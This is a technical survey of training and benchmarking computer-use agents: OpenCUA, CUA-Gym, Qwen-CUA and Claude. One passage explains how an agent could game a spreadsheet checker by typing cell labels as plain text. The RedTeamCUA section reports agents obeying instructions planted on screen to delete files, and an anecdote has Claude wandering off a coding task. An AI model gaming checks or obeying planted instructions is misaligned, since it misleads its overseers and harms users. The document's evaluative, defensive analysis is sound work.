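Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe broader training on screenshots from phones, websites and desktops in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*. They took multi-step tasks from public datasets and agent frameworks running in virtual environments, and converted them to one set of actions. People and models then wrote a reason for each step after seeing the correct action highlighted and the next screenshot. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds a "self-evolving" system for producing trajectories, with people checking selected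 examples.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.6% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% | 35% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning version | 57.1% | 63.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 61.8% | 62.0% | 38.1% |

Between the first two models, clicking accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 42 percentage points, while success on OSWorld rose by only 6. The large gain on OSWorld came later, with Qwen3-VL, and the model with 32 billion parameters beat the one with 235 billion. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* includes ablations of the image encoder and its connection to the language model but not of the agent data, so it is unclear whether the new trajectories caused the gain.

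### Recording people at work

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNet Tool, a program that runs in the background while people use their own computers and records screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees. Annotators review each recording before uploading it, and both a human reviewer and GPT-4o check it for private information.

Annotators chose their own tasks, working from a list of about 200 applications and websites. The team asked for more than 15 steps per task and rejected tasks with fewer than 5. The resulting AgentNet dataset has 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites and average 18.6 steps. Nearly a third involve more than one application or website.

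A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse and keyboard events, far too many to train on, so software reduces them by rule. It joins successive key presses into one typed string, turns Ctrl and C into a single hotkey, adds up small scrolls, and discards the pointer's path on the way to a click. Typing "cookies" into a search box becomes one action instead of fourteen key presses and releases.

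Each action also needs a screenshot from just before it. For a click, the software goes back to before the pointer started moving and takes the last visibly different frame. If it used a frame from the moment of the click, the pointer would already be on the button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

### Reasoning that admits mistakes

A model trained directly on about 27,000 of these recordings completed only 4.4 per cent of OSWorld's tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that more such data helped little. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three roles to add the missing reasoning. A reflector compares the screenshots before and after each step and judges whether it was correct and necessary. A generator writes the thought for the step, using the earlier reflections, the goal and the action the person took. A summariser rewrites vague task descriptions and scores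 the whole recording.

The annotators could make mistakes. If someone opened the wrong menu, training skips that step, but the next thought can describe the error and how to recover from it. This resembles post-reflection in UI-TARS, except that the mistakes are a person's rather than the model's.

The reasoning comes in three lengths. The shortest only names the action, the middle one adds a thought, and the longest also describes the screen. The model trains on all three and uses the middle one when carrying out tasks.

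The generator receives the correct action in advance, as in the method that failed for ByteDance. OpenCUA's results suggest that reasoning written this way can still be useful, perhaps because the generator also had the next screenshot and a record of earlier errors. The following tests used Qwen2-VL-7B on OSWorld.

| What changed | Alternative | OpenCUA's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 7,000 recordings: 9.8% | 27,000 recordings: 18.5% |
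| Style of reasoning | Short: 11.5% | Reflective: 15.3% |
| Lengths used in training | Middle only: 13.1% | All three: 18.5% |
| Length used when working | Shortest: 16.9% | Middle: 18.5% |

Reflection added about 14 solved tasks, and the mixture of lengths added about 20. The last comparison is much weaker evidence, because the difference is six tasks and three runs of OpenCUA's largest model differed by eight.

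A history of three screenshots also worked substantially better than one, since the current screen alone doesn't show what the last click changed. Five worked little better than three, used about 3,000 more tokens and slowed training. Keeping the full text of earlier thoughts worked no better than keeping a list of earlier actions, which agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found in a different agent.

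General text made up 35 per cent of the training mix in the main experiment. Removing it made the agent slightly worse, even though the text was unrelated to computer screens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general text helps the model understand instructions.

### From 5 to 45 per cent

Wang and colleagues applied the method to five open models, four of them from the Qwen family. The table gives results on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps.

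| Model | Starting checkpoint | Training tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | Kimi-VL-A3B | 20 billion | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 30 billion | – | 23.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 200 billion | – | 26.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct | About 95 billion | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 266 billion | 5.0% | 45.0% |

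A rise of 40 points, or about 144 tasks, is far too large to be chance. Better clicking can't be the main cause either, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B clicks more accurately than OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro (39.4 against 23.7 per cent) but completed only 3.9 per cent of the live tasks, compared with 23.1 per cent for the smaller model.

Much of the gain probably came from making fewer mistakes per step. AgentNetBench, the project's test on 100 held-out recordings, accepts several valid actions at each step. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 64.8 per cent of steps right before training and 79.1 per cent afterwards. If a task required ten correct steps in a row and errors were independent, the model would complete 1.3 per cent of tasks before training and 9.6 per cent afterwards, a sevenfold increase. The held-out recordings resemble the training data, so the improvement on unfamiliar screens may be smaller.

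The before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human demonstrations. The 72-billion-parameter model also trained on grounding data, general data from Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, and 8,000 trajectories by o3 with Jedi, a stronger agent than the finished model. Claude supplied the reasoning. Because the model learned from stronger AI systems as well as from people, it would be an overstatement to call the result a success for human data. The 72-billion version's lead over the 32-billion one is also hard to attribute to any one cause, since the larger model had more of nearly everything.

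The "before" scores are uncertain too. A general model may fail because the harness requires a format it has not learned, and fine-tuning can teach it that format as well as any skills it lacks. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* gives the 72-billion-parameter model a score of 8.8 per cent on the original OSWorld, nearly twice its later score on the repaired edition. Wang and colleagues also replaced Qwen's method of encoding positions with a simpler one to suit Moonshot's training software, so the extra training was not the only difference between the original and fine-tuned models.

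Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment in full because much of the training data is unreleased. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on 41,428 recordings, nearly twice as many as the public dataset contains. Moonshot recorded about 23,800 Ubuntu tasks and released about 5,000 of them. The unreleased recordings are probably the most valuable for the OSWorld score, because OSWorld runs on Ubuntu and Ubuntu recordings helped most on it in the project's tests. The team excluded tasks that overlapped with OSWorld, which XLANG Lab also maintains.

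To isolate the effect of the demonstrations, someone would have to train separate versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same mix with no trajectories, with only the human trajectories, and with both the human trajectories and the o3 runs.

### Learning from videos

YouTube has a vast number of software demonstrations, but the videos don't record where people clicked. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the clicks. They collected 55,000 videos, totalling about 10,000 hours, and used a cursor detector to cut out slides and talking heads. One model then marked when each click, scroll or burst of typing began and ended. A second model worked out the action's position or the text typed. GPT-5 wrote a short thought for each step from the screenshots, the detected action and up to a minute of speech before and after it.

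This method produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, over three times as many as in AgentNet. The speech in the videos helps because presenters often explain what they are about to do, whereas with a silent recording the reason has to be guessed. But the method still depends on human recordings, because both detection models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on OpenCUA's logs of real clicks and keystrokes.

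Lu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the videos and then on human demonstrations. It completed 15.8 per cent of OSWorld-Verified tasks, against 9.3 per cent for a copy trained only on the demonstrations. Part of this 6.5-point gain came from extra computation while the agent was running. The copy trained on the videos also had 26 billion more tokens of training. On AgentNetBench, which is less noisy, accuracy rose from 64.1 to 69.3 per cent.

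OpenCUA-7B started from the same checkpoint and scored considerably higher on both tests, at 26.7 and 75.2 per cent. It had about six times as much training in total, so this does not prove that a recorded step is more useful than a recovered one, but it does suggest that the videos had not yet removed the need for human recordings. The comparison also calls for caution because the two papers report different AgentNetBench scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lu and colleagues give 38.5 per cent and Wang and colleagues give 48.0, a difference larger than the gain from the videos.

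This work soon fed back into Qwen. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* cites VideoAgentTrek in its account of GUI data and lists three OpenCUA authors as core contributors. The general Qwen3-VL models then outscored OpenCUA's smaller specialised models. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 33.9 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter version 41.0 per cent, although Alibaba's test settings may differ from those of the official runs.

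### Where demonstrations run out

AgentNet took six months to build and cost about $32,000, including the written reasoning, or less than $1.50 per task, which is cheap for the gains it produced. In OpenCUA's tests, increasing the number of Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the average score on three benchmarks by 72 per cent in relative terms, and increasing the number of Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125 per cent. These gains work out at about 40 per cent for each doubling of the data. If that rate held, which is unlikely as scores climb, four more doublings would take Qwen2-VL-7B from 18.5 to about 71 per cent on OSWorld and require about 430,000 recordings and $600,000. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group probably couldn't.

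The gains clearly levelled off for recordings without reasoning, but with reasoning, scores were still rising at the largest amount tested. Those gains may have begun to slow, since OpenCUA-7B scored only 3.6 points higher than OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B despite having 50% more recordings, a newer base and nearly seven times the training tokens. But the two models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

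Recovery is the more serious weakness. Annotators make some mistakes, but they seldom click the same unresponsive button ten times, as the agents do. In one run, OpenCUA had to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. It reached the right settings page in three clicks but missed the "Developer mode" switch, went to Google's online store and tried to sign in. It then abandoned the sign-in as unnecessary and returned to the settings page six steps later, where it found the switch. The reflective training worked in this case, but the agent recovered more slowly than a person would.

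Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 lifted OpenCUA-72B's score from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent, but raising it to 100 barely improved the result, to 45.0. Failed attempts under the 100-step limit averaged 41 steps, so at least 59 per cent of them ended before reaching it. Wang and colleagues list premature stopping among the common errors, along with missing knowledge, such as the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, and imprecise selection, such as failing to highlight only the 2 in "H2O". More recordings could teach a model to use VLOOKUP, but they are less likely to teach it to recognise when it has wrongly judged a task finished, because demonstrators usually stop when the task really is done.

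The OpenCUA models could complete many tasks that they usually failed. Allowed 50 steps per task, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B solved 18.4 per cent of OSWorld's tasks on a single attempt, but 39.2 per cent at least once in 16 attempts. Even with random sampling switched off, small differences such as the date on the computer could decide whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning, which Alibaba later used to train Qwen-CUA, rewards these occasional successes, so it is a more direct way to make them reliable than copying more demonstrations.

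## Qwen-CUA: reinforcement learning on 40,000 checkable tasks

OpenCUA's models often completed a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. Qwen-CUA, which Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab released in August 2026, was trained with reinforcement learning to succeed more often. It attempted tasks on thousands of virtual computers, and a program checked each result. *Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail for training on this scale, including most of the reinforcement learning settings and scores for individual applications. It doesn't give the number of human demonstrations or name the models that served as teachers.

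Qwen-CUA has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the files take up about 807 gigabytes. The model card, xlangai's *Qwen CUA*, describes running it on eight high-memory graphics chips.

### Screenshots and memory

The model receives only screenshots, with no accessibility tree, page code or command line. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, and it can also wait, request a new screenshot, ask the user a question, or end the task as a success or a failure. It gives screen coordinates as whole numbers from 0 to 999.

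Long tasks produce more screenshots than the model can take in. At Qwen3-VL's rate of about 2,000 tokens per screenshot, 200 screenshots would need about 400,000 tokens, but the model's limit is 262,144. The harness therefore keeps at most 20 screenshots visible. When a new one would bring the total above 20, the harness replaces the ten oldest with a short fixed text and keeps the reasoning and actions from those steps.

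| Step | Screenshots replaced | Screenshots still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 20 |
| 21 | 1 to 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 1 to 10 | 20 |
| 31 | 1 to 20 | 11 |

Removing ten screenshots at a time saves computation. A model can store its calculations for the beginning of an input and reuse them, but only while that beginning stays the same. If the harness dropped one old screenshot at every step, the input would keep changing near its start, and the model would recompute nearly everything after that point. Removing them in blocks of ten limits this recomputation to once every ten steps.

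The drawback is that the model sometimes sees only 11 screenshots. If it saw a figure on a receipt at step 8 and did not write it down, it can no longer see that figure at step 21. It is also unclear how much the longer visual history helps. *Qwen-CUA* includes no comparison with a smaller limit, and OpenCUA gained little from using five screenshots instead of three, though its tasks were shorter.

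### Mock websites and professional software

The team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors on Alibaba's cloud, enough to run tens of thousands of computers at once. The final reinforcement learning run used up to 2,000 computers at a time.

Some of these computers ran desktop programs, including creative, scientific and engineering software, with realistic files already in place. Others used mock websites, because real sites require logins, limit the number of requests and can't be reset after each attempt. A mock site imitates the layout and functions of a real product, but software can load any starting data into it, inspect the result and reset the site.

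Much of this method comes from *CUA-Gym*, a dataset that several of the same people had published in May. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 mock sites and combined them with 16 desktop applications. They used American occupational data and Anthropic's statistics on how people use AI at work to choose what to imitate. For each site, one AI agent researched the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the code, and a third clicked through every control and reported faults. The finished mocks average about 6,000 lines of code. The same mail site can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another.

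To test whether training on a wider range of sites helps, Wang and colleagues trained copies of a model on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A copy trained on 3,000 runs from 80 sites did modestly better on OSWorld-Verified than one trained on 3,000 runs from 10 sites. Doubling the number of runs from the 80 sites to 6,000 helped considerably more. They conclude that more data can't replace variety, but to show that, they would also have needed a copy trained on 6,000 runs from only 10 sites.

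### Writing a task and its checker

Each training task needs an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the final state from 0 to 1. People need hours to write one set, so CUA-Gym uses AI agents. One agent, the generator, prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. Another, the discriminator, writes the scoring program from the instruction and the state of the two machines. It can't read the generator's code, because its program might then check whether the agent being trained followed the generator's procedure instead of whether it completed the task.

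The scoring program must give 0 to the untouched machine and 1 to the finished one. A scan also rejects shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. The system discards any task that still fails these tests after five rounds. Several language models then vote on the remaining tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts them to expose any that are impossible or trivial. These two stages removed about 4,400 tasks and left 32,112.

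In one task, a spreadsheet lists five employee numbers in column A, and the agent must use the TEXT function in column B to pad them to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. The scoring program awards:

- 0.40 if cell B2 contains the right kind of formula
- 0.30 for the same kind of formula in B3 to B6, divided equally among the four cells
- 0.30 for references to the matching cells in column A, divided equally among the five rows

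An agent that fills in only B2 gets 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. But to award the last 0.30, the published code checks for the characters "A2" in cell B2, "A3" in B3 and so on, without requiring a formula. An agent that typed those labels as plain text would get 0.30 without doing anything useful, and if every other attempt scored zero, training would reinforce this. The tests on the two machines can't catch the problem because both machines get the right score.

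Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such loopholes may remain in CUA-Gym. They also note that a program checking only the final state can't distinguish a careful edit from one that destroys a file and then recreates it.

### The 40,000 tasks

Qwen-CUA extends this approach to about 40,000 tasks of three kinds. Environment tasks teach the model to operate one program or site, and the team sampled them from lists of the features of that program or site. User-interactive tasks leave out information the model needs, which a simulated user provides only if asked. The score still depends on the final state of the computer, so the model gets no credit just for asking.

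Long workflows require the model to move back and forth between applications, files and services. The team built them in phases, each with its own check. For an expense claim, three successive checks might confirm that the receipts are in the right folder, the amounts are in a spreadsheet and the form has gone to the manager. Once a phase passes its check, software saves the computer's state and starts the next phase from there. This makes each phase easier to write and audit, while the full chain still serves as one long task.

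However, the reinforcement learning capped each attempt at 100 turns. Qwen-CUA later averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long workflows, so much of that test went beyond the longest attempts in this stage of training.

For comparison, *SCALECUA* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Z.AI, describes more than 24,000 automatically generated tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were good enough for reinforcement learning. Its agent scored 68.7 per cent on OSWorld.

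### Demonstrations and repeated rounds

Some skills are too hard to discover by trial and error, so the team recorded people at work, as OpenCUA had done. But it recorded them on desktops with a person's own files, history and preferences, and in specialist software such as Blender, a 3D graphics program. A model was then given each action and wrote the reasoning for it, and a filter removed reasoning that didn't fit the screen or the action.

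Supervised training went through several rounds. After each one, the team looked for demonstration tasks the model still failed and for applications where it was weak. Teacher models produced new demonstrations for the failed tasks, and people recorded more. The next round used the improved data but restarted from the same earlier checkpoint, so a round's quirks could carry over only through the data. Reinforcement learning came after these rounds.

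### Rewards for whole attempts

For each task, the model makes 20 attempts, and the system keeps the first 16 that end without a technical fault. The scoring program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r + δ)

Here δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula is otherwise the one GTA1 uses for single clicks, so if two of eight attempts succeed, each success again gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

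Partial credit distinguishes more finely between attempts. Suppose four attempts at the spreadsheet task earn 1, 0.46, 0.46 and 0. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about +1.47, −0.06, −0.06 and −1.36, and the two half-finished attempts have almost no influence on training.

Every thought and action in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a wrong click that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. UI-TARS-2 used a second network to estimate which steps helped. Qwen-CUA instead relies on a large number of attempts, over which useful steps should occur in successes more often than useless ones. The full run had 1,000 updates of 128 tasks each, used up to about two million attempts, and took about five days on 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

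A long attempt doesn't fit into the 144,000 tokens available in training, so the system cuts it into overlapping views, each with older screenshots replaced by text as in normal use. Every view receives the reward of the whole attempt. This lets the model also learn from the last steps of a long attempt, where many tasks succeed or fail.

### A soft gate instead of a hard limit

UI-TARS-2's training clips ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If ρ has moved too far in the direction of the update, the token contributes nothing to that update.

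Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace this cut-off with a gradual one. Their method, SAPO, multiplies each token's contribution by a weight w:

w = 4p(1 − p), where p = σ(τ(ρ − 1))

As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The table compares this weighting with a hard limit of 1.2 for tokens in a successful attempt, using τ = 1.

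| Ratio ρ | Weight with a hard limit | Weight with the soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen-CUA. A small update can send a token through different parts of the network, so its probability may jump. CUA-Gym used an earlier method, GSPO, which averages the ratio over a whole sequence and clips the sequence as a unit. A few tokens with extreme ratios can then waste an entire attempt, which is a large loss when one attempt takes up to a hundred screenshots. SAPO reduces the weight of only those tokens.

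SAPO also sets τ higher for failed attempts, at 1.05 instead of 1.0, because making one token less likely makes others more likely. Most of those others are wrong, since the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of tokens. At a ratio of 3, the higher setting lowers the weight from 0.42 to 0.39.

In tests on mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues found that SAPO stayed stable for longer than GSPO and another clipping method, both of which collapsed early. Training was most stable when the temperature for failed attempts was 1.05 and least stable when it was 0.95. That is a large effect for such a small change, and they report no repeated runs, so part of it may be chance. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that results depend heavily on the temperature. *Qwen-CUA* calls the two temperatures important for long computer tasks but does not compare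 them with other settings or with clipping.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Tasks that the model always solves or always fails teach it nothing, because every advantage is zero. Before each reinforcement learning run, the team therefore had the current model try every candidate task eight times and kept only those with one to seven successes. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of keeping it is:

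1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate p | Chance of keeping the task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

The rule therefore removes about two thirds of the tasks that the model completes 5 per cent of the time. Many of these could have taught the model something, since a group of 16 attempts at such a task has a 56 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But the hardest tasks need the most computing per success, and the team repeats the selection before each run, so a task removed once may be kept later, when the model is stronger.

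### What reinforcement learning added

The final round of reinforcement learning raised the average score on held-out tasks from several applications from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates. The score then fell to 0.762 by update 1,000. The team used the checkpoint from update 800 in its benchmark tests. Because it was the best of many checkpoints on the same tasks used to measure the gain, the measured gain is slightly larger than the real one.

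Qwen-CUA scored 86.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3.7, the team's baseline. The whole recipe therefore closed 48 per cent of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect one. The final round of reinforcement learning closed about 14 per cent of the equivalent gap on the held-out tasks. These are different tests, so the percentages can't be subtracted, but most of the improvement probably came from the better demonstrations and the earlier rounds.

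The comparison with Qwen3.7 also does not isolate the effect of Qwen-CUA's training. *Qwen-CUA* does not present Qwen3.7 as the model's starting point. In the team's own tests, Qwen3.7 ran with thinking turned off, while Qwen-CUA ran with it on in at least one benchmark. The team took most of the other models' scores from official reports, so it is unclear how many of Qwen3.7's scores this difference affects.

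CUA-Gym provides a better controlled estimate for a smaller model. Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters scored 54.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified. It scored about 53 after supervised training on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 62.1 after reinforcement learning, so the whole gain came from reinforcement learning. The version with 397 billion parameters, the same size as Qwen-CUA, rose from 62.2 to 72.6 with both kinds of training. Wang and colleagues ran each of these large experiments only once. Reinforcement learning perhaps had more room to improve the CUA-Gym models because their supervised training used just 3,578 demonstrations, whereas Qwen-CUA had already been through several rounds of improved data.

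### Results on eight benchmarks

All models in the table used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OSWorld 2.0's binary completion score counts only fully correct tasks, while its partial completion score also gives credit for partly correct ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen-CUA | Qwen3.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Short desktop tasks | 86.2 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
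| OSWorld 2.0, binary | Long workflows, fully correct | 18.5 | 2.5 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | Long workflows, with partial credit | 48.4 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| MyPCBench | One person's files, accounts and history | 58.7 | 51.6 | 47.3 | 62.0 |
| MacAgentBench | Programs on Apple computers | 69.2 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
| Gym-Anything | A wide range of software | 46.3 | 33.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 |
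| ScienceBoard | Scientific software | 64.5 | 35.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| WebArena | Websites | 64.2 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| RedTeamCUA, task success | Ordinary tasks during an attack | 74.0 | 70.5 | 75.7 | 80.7 |

Qwen-CUA beat Qwen3.7 on all eight tests and GPT-5.5 on five of them. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Qwen-CUA on all but OSWorld-Verified and MacAgentBench. Qwen-CUA's largest lead over Qwen3.7 was on ScienceBoard, where it completed 109 of 169 tasks and Qwen3.7 completed 60. The 109 included 8 of the 26 tasks in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Qwen3.7 solved none of the Lean tasks.

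Several of the close results are effectively ties. On ScienceBoard, Qwen-CUA and GPT-5.5 differ by one task. On Gym-Anything, GPT-5.5 was limited to 8,192 tokens and the other models in the table to 32,768, which could easily account for a gap of 0.7 points. The team also left out 100 of that benchmark's environments, many because they failed to start. On MacAgentBench, the official checker gave Qwen-CUA zero on all 12 clock tasks, although the recordings suggest it had done them correctly. Full credit would add about 1.8 points, but the other models may have lost the same points.

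The improvement was uneven across the 184 tasks in MyPCBench, which are set on a desktop with 17 simulated web applications and a made-up owner's files and messages. The scores in the table count only perfect results. Qwen-CUA completed 63 per cent of long tasks perfectly, compared with 46 per cent for Claude and 27 per cent for GPT-5.5. But in the "contradiction" category it scored only 31 per cent, behind GPT-5.5 at 69, Claude at 62 and even Qwen3.7 at 38. Qwen3.7 was also better at retrieving information, scoring 86 per cent to Qwen-CUA's 64. The training seems to have improved persistence more than judgement, though some of these categories contain few tasks.

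The team used the same recipe to train Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with over a trillion parameters. It scored 87.6 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, completing about five more tasks than Qwen-CUA. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored 21.2 per cent for binary completion and 53.3 per cent for partial completion. The increase in model size helped more on OSWorld 2.0's long workflows, probably because OSWorld-Verified left little room for improvement.

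### Tokens and turns

Qwen-CUA averaged only 3,606 output tokens per task on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are short. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0 per cent with a similar number of tokens and 83.3 per cent with about 21,800. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain Qwen-CUA's lead on this test.

On the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA used about 244,600 output tokens per task, 68 times as many as on shorter tasks. Qwen-CUA-Max used about 135,100 and scored higher. These counts exclude screenshot processing.

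Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 106 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 84 for GPT-5.5. The team attributes part of the gap to Claude and GPT-5.5 being able to carry out several actions in one turn, while Qwen-CUA "emits a single native action per turn". However, the appendix lists 248 executed actions over those 219 turns, and 18.8 actions over 14.2 turns on OSWorld-Verified, which suggests that some turns contained more than one action. CUA-Gym's models learned during reinforcement learning to combine predictable actions, such as typing text and then pressing a key, which shortened their runs by 33 to 45 per cent. Qwen-CUA may have learned to do this to a lesser extent.

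### Adding a command line

The team repeated MyPCBench with a command line available alongside the screen.

| Model | Average turns, screen only | With command line | Perfect tasks, screen only | With command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 63.6 | 49.1 | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.7 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 51.6% | 41.8% |

Both models needed about 23 per cent fewer turns but completed fewer tasks. Qwen-CUA completed about seven fewer, which could be chance, and Qwen3.7 about 18 fewer, which is less likely to be. In Agent S3, by contrast, a coding agent saved time and raised the score. The Qwen team attributes its result to the models not having learned when to switch between the screen and the command line, which is plausible because the training it describes used only the screen. A model may also change a file with a command and then fail to detect that the program on the screen still shows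 the old version.

Training on both screen actions and a command line could fix this. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* presents a separate agent that combines the two, and *RecreationWorld* (2026) offers training environments for agents that do the same.

### Instructions planted on the screen

An agent that reads the screen may obey instructions that an attacker has put there, such as an instruction to delete a folder in a forum post or shared file. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. RedTeamCUA tests it on three platforms: ownCloud for files, Rocket.Chat for messages and a copy of Reddit for forum posts. It records how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds.

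| Task success / attack success | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ownCloud | 93.1% / 50.3% | 94.8% / 27.1% | 100.0% / 37.2% | 97.9% / 0.7% |
| Rocket.Chat | 28.8% / 24.7% | 32.6% / 7.6% | 31.2% / 4.2% | 48.3% / 0.0% |
| Reddit | 89.6% / 34.7% | 94.4% / 14.6% | 95.8% / 5.6% | 95.8% / 1.4% |
| Overall | 70.5% / 36.6% | 74.0% / 16.4% | 75.7% / 15.6% | 80.7% / 0.7% |

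An agent can have a low attack rate without resisting attacks. It may never manage to open the message containing the harmful instruction, or it may try to follow the instruction and fail, as it might at any other task. Qwen-CUA's attack rate was 7.6 per cent on Rocket.Chat and 27.1 per cent on ownCloud, but it completed only a third of the Rocket.Chat tasks, so it may have met or carried out fewer attacks there.

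Weakness can't explain the improvement over Qwen3.7, because Qwen-CUA completed slightly more of the users' tasks on all three platforms and still fell for far fewer attacks. The team describes no training against attacks, so the cause is unknown. Weakness can't explain Claude's result either, since Claude had the highest overall task success and an attack rate of only 0.7 per cent. Qwen-CUA still obeyed the attacker in about one test in six.

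The model card recommends running the model on isolated computers without private accounts and requiring human approval for payments, uploads and other consequential steps. The team's internal Chrome extension works this way. In the published example, Qwen-CUA chooses and configures a cloud server but asks the user to confirm before it applies the settings, and again before it enlarges the disk. Such pauses help only if the software recognises the dangerous step, and an attack may require only an ordinary action, such as copying a file.

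## Claude: computer use inside a general commercial model

Claude has the longest record in computer use of any large commercial model. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop from screenshots. It was the first large commercial model that customers could use this way with ordinary software, though developers had to supply the computer and the harness. In an early test by the software developer Simon Willison, the model filled several squares of a Sudoku puzzle with invalid numbers. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private and has published only a few paragraphs on how it trained the model to use computers, whereas Alibaba released Qwen-CUA with most of its reinforcement learning settings.

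### What Anthropic has disclosed about training

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published with the release, emphasises clicking most. Claude receives a screenshot and works out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Anthropic calls training the model to count pixels accurately "critical", and compares the problem to language models' trouble counting the letter A in "banana". GPT-4V had the same weakness, so other developers added a separate clicking module. The UI-TARS paper reports that Claude hit most of the targets on ScreenSpot, so Anthropic's training seems to have largely removed the weakness.

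Claude practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access for safety reasons. Anthropic reports that the skill carried over to other software faster than its researchers expected, and that the model corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle. Claude scored 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, against 7.7 per cent for the next best model working from screenshots.

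If this account is complete, Claude learned most of what it knew about office programs and browsers from its general training, and the special training mainly taught it to click and to act in steps. That is plausible, because a model also learned little from OpenCUA's recordings until the developers added written reasoning. But the account introduces the practice programs with "such as", so there may have been others, and outsiders can't check how many screenshots and software tutorials the general training contained.

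Anthropic has not disclosed how much data it used, whether the model learned from human demonstrations, reinforcement learning or both, or how it rewarded success. The training sections of its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, cover all of a model's skills together. They describe training on public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, then further training towards the behaviour Anthropic wants. The 2024 account therefore can't be assumed to apply to later models. Claude's large gains since then could come from training on thousands of virtual computers like Alibaba's, from better general models, or from both.

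The first version was slow and often made mistakes. It couldn't yet drag, and because it received separate screenshots instead of video, it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude clicked the wrong control and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

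### The interface in 2026

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions. Besides clicking, typing and scrolling, Claude can now drag, hold down a key, wait, and get the cursor's position. Developers can switch actions off but can't change their format, because it is built into the model. This suggests that Anthropic trained Claude on these specific actions. Claude ends a task by replying in text without requesting another action.

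Developers must shrink large screenshots before sending them. For models before Opus 4.7, the documentation gives a scale factor:

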